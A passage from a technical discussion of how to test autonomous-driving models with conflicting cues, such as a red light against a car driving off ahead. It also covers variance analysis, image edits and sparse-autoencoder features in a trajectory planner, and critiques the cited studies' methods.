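Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the share of shape answers among answers that match either cue doesn't show how often a network recognises the cues. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same share as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet networks choose from all their labels, the networks gave the shape's label for only 4% of the original conflict images, the texture's label for 21%, and a label that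 matched neither cue for about three-quarters.

These problems suggest how to design a conflict test for driving. Suppose the test car approaches a junction behind another car. The signal and the car ahead can agree or disagree:

| Signal | Car ahead | Correct plan | Scenes in which the model plans to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Standing | Stop | 98% |
| Green | Driving off | Drive on | 3% |
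| Green | Standing | Stop | 94% |
| Red | Driving off | Stop | 35% |

In the last row, the car ahead is running the red light, and the model follows it in up to 65% of scenes. Turning the signal green while the car ahead stands still changes the stopping rate by only 4 points, so a test limited to ordinary queues would miss this danger. The test also needs the two rows in which the cues agree, because stopping is correct in both conflict rows and a model that always stops would pass them.

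The tester should first check that each cue works alone at the same distance. If the model stops for a red light on an empty road 95% of the time, it can detect the lamp, and the 35% means that the moving car often outweighs the light. If it stops only 40% of the time on an empty road, the lamp may simply be too small in the image. The tester should also vary the strength of the rival cue, for example by placing the moving car 5, 10, 20 and 40 m ahead. Plans that neither stop nor drive on normally, such as creeping over the line, should be counted as a third outcome.

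Cues also conflict in recorded driving. In another of Qiao and colleagues' scenes, a light has just turned green but a car is still stopped in front. Some models planned to accelerate at once and others planned to wait, and even models with low average path errors differed on this. However, this is only one scene, and it has no matching version without the car ahead.

### Crossing images with routes and motion histories

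Gagvani and colleagues used a crossed design on a much larger scale, with whole images instead of single cues. Their model turns the car's motion history and a route instruction (left, straight or right) into a list of 384 numbers, then updates the list with information from the front-camera image. It generates 50 candidate paths from the final list and selects the one with the best predicted score.

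Such numbers are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the list as internal features, with at most 24 active at a time. The team hoped each feature would then correspond to something people could name. Many of the features fell into four groups that matched left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the model receives the route and speed as inputs.

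To measure how much the image matters, the team took 9,000 images, balanced across the three routes and between moving and stationary cars. They ran each image with every combination of the three route instructions and two artificial histories, one stationary and one at a steady 5.96 m/s, for a total of 54,000 runs. They then used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in an output among the inputs and their interactions.

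The stopping table at the start of this section shows how the division works. The main effects are 46 and 47 points, and half the interaction is 44. The shares are proportional to the squares of these numbers, so the light accounts for 34% of the variation, the car for 35% and the interaction for 31%. For the model's internal features, the full breakdown, including the interactions, was:

| Source of variation | Share |
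|---|---|
| Route | 26.1% |
| Motion history | 24.0% |
| Route and history together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and route together | 7.2% |
| Image and history together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The image accounts for another 18.5% through its interactions with the other inputs, on top of its own share. An interaction between image and history means the same scene affects the features differently depending on whether the car is moving. Gagvani and colleagues argue that the model combines the image with the car's motion and route, because all the image terms would be zero if it only copied the other inputs.

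The image has some influence, but the 18.5% may overstate how much the inputs interact in the planner itself. The autoencoder keeps only the 24 strongest features, so a strong route signal can push out an image feature. That would create an interaction even if the planner simply added the two signals. Dividing the variation in the planned path in the same way would avoid this problem and require no extra runs.

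### Edits and internal features

The team next edited single objects. A vision-language model proposed a suitable edit for 615 of the 1,000 scenes they processed. The main analysis covers 193 lights turned from green to red, 95 from red to green, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. The edits changed particular internal features. In the published examples, edits that gave the car a reason to stop shortened the planned path or added braking.

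Some edits went wrong. In one, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. The team also lists as a failure a case where a clear stop sign barely shortened the path, but if the image is good, that is a finding about the model. Excluding such cases from the averages would make the model look more responsive than it is. The team also ran no placebo edits to show how much the editing alone changed the features.

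Finally, the team tested whether the features that responded to the edits also affect braking. They raised one feature at a time, ran the rest of the planner and measured the planned braking. If a feature had become more active when a light turned red, raising it should increase braking. Across the edits that added red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

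A match of 61% is not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss, and the right baseline may be higher than 50%. If 70% of the chosen features became more active after the edits and 70% increased braking when forced up, the directions would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) even if the two were unrelated. Gagvani and colleagues call the agreement moderate and note that some features that respond to edits do not clearly affect braking.

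Individual features can have much more consistent effects. Forcing up the best feature for braking increased braking in all 64 scenes tested. However, the team picked this feature from 340, and it belongs to the group that is active in fast straight driving. It does affect braking in this model, but that does not make it a feature for red lights.

All this adds little to comparing the planned paths when deciding whether the model depends on a traffic light. The change from driving on to a full stop is already direct evidence, whichever features changed inside the model. A stronger internal test would start with the edited red-light scene and return only the changed features to their green-light values. If the model then planned to drive on, the light would be affecting the plan through those features.

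Internal features could be more useful when cues are redundant. If turning the light green while a stopped car is still ahead leaves the path unchanged but clearly changes the features, the information about the light has reached the planner. That information may still not affect the path, as with the obstacles that Alpamayo-1.5 registered but drove into. The tester can check whether it does by removing the stopped car and changing the light again.
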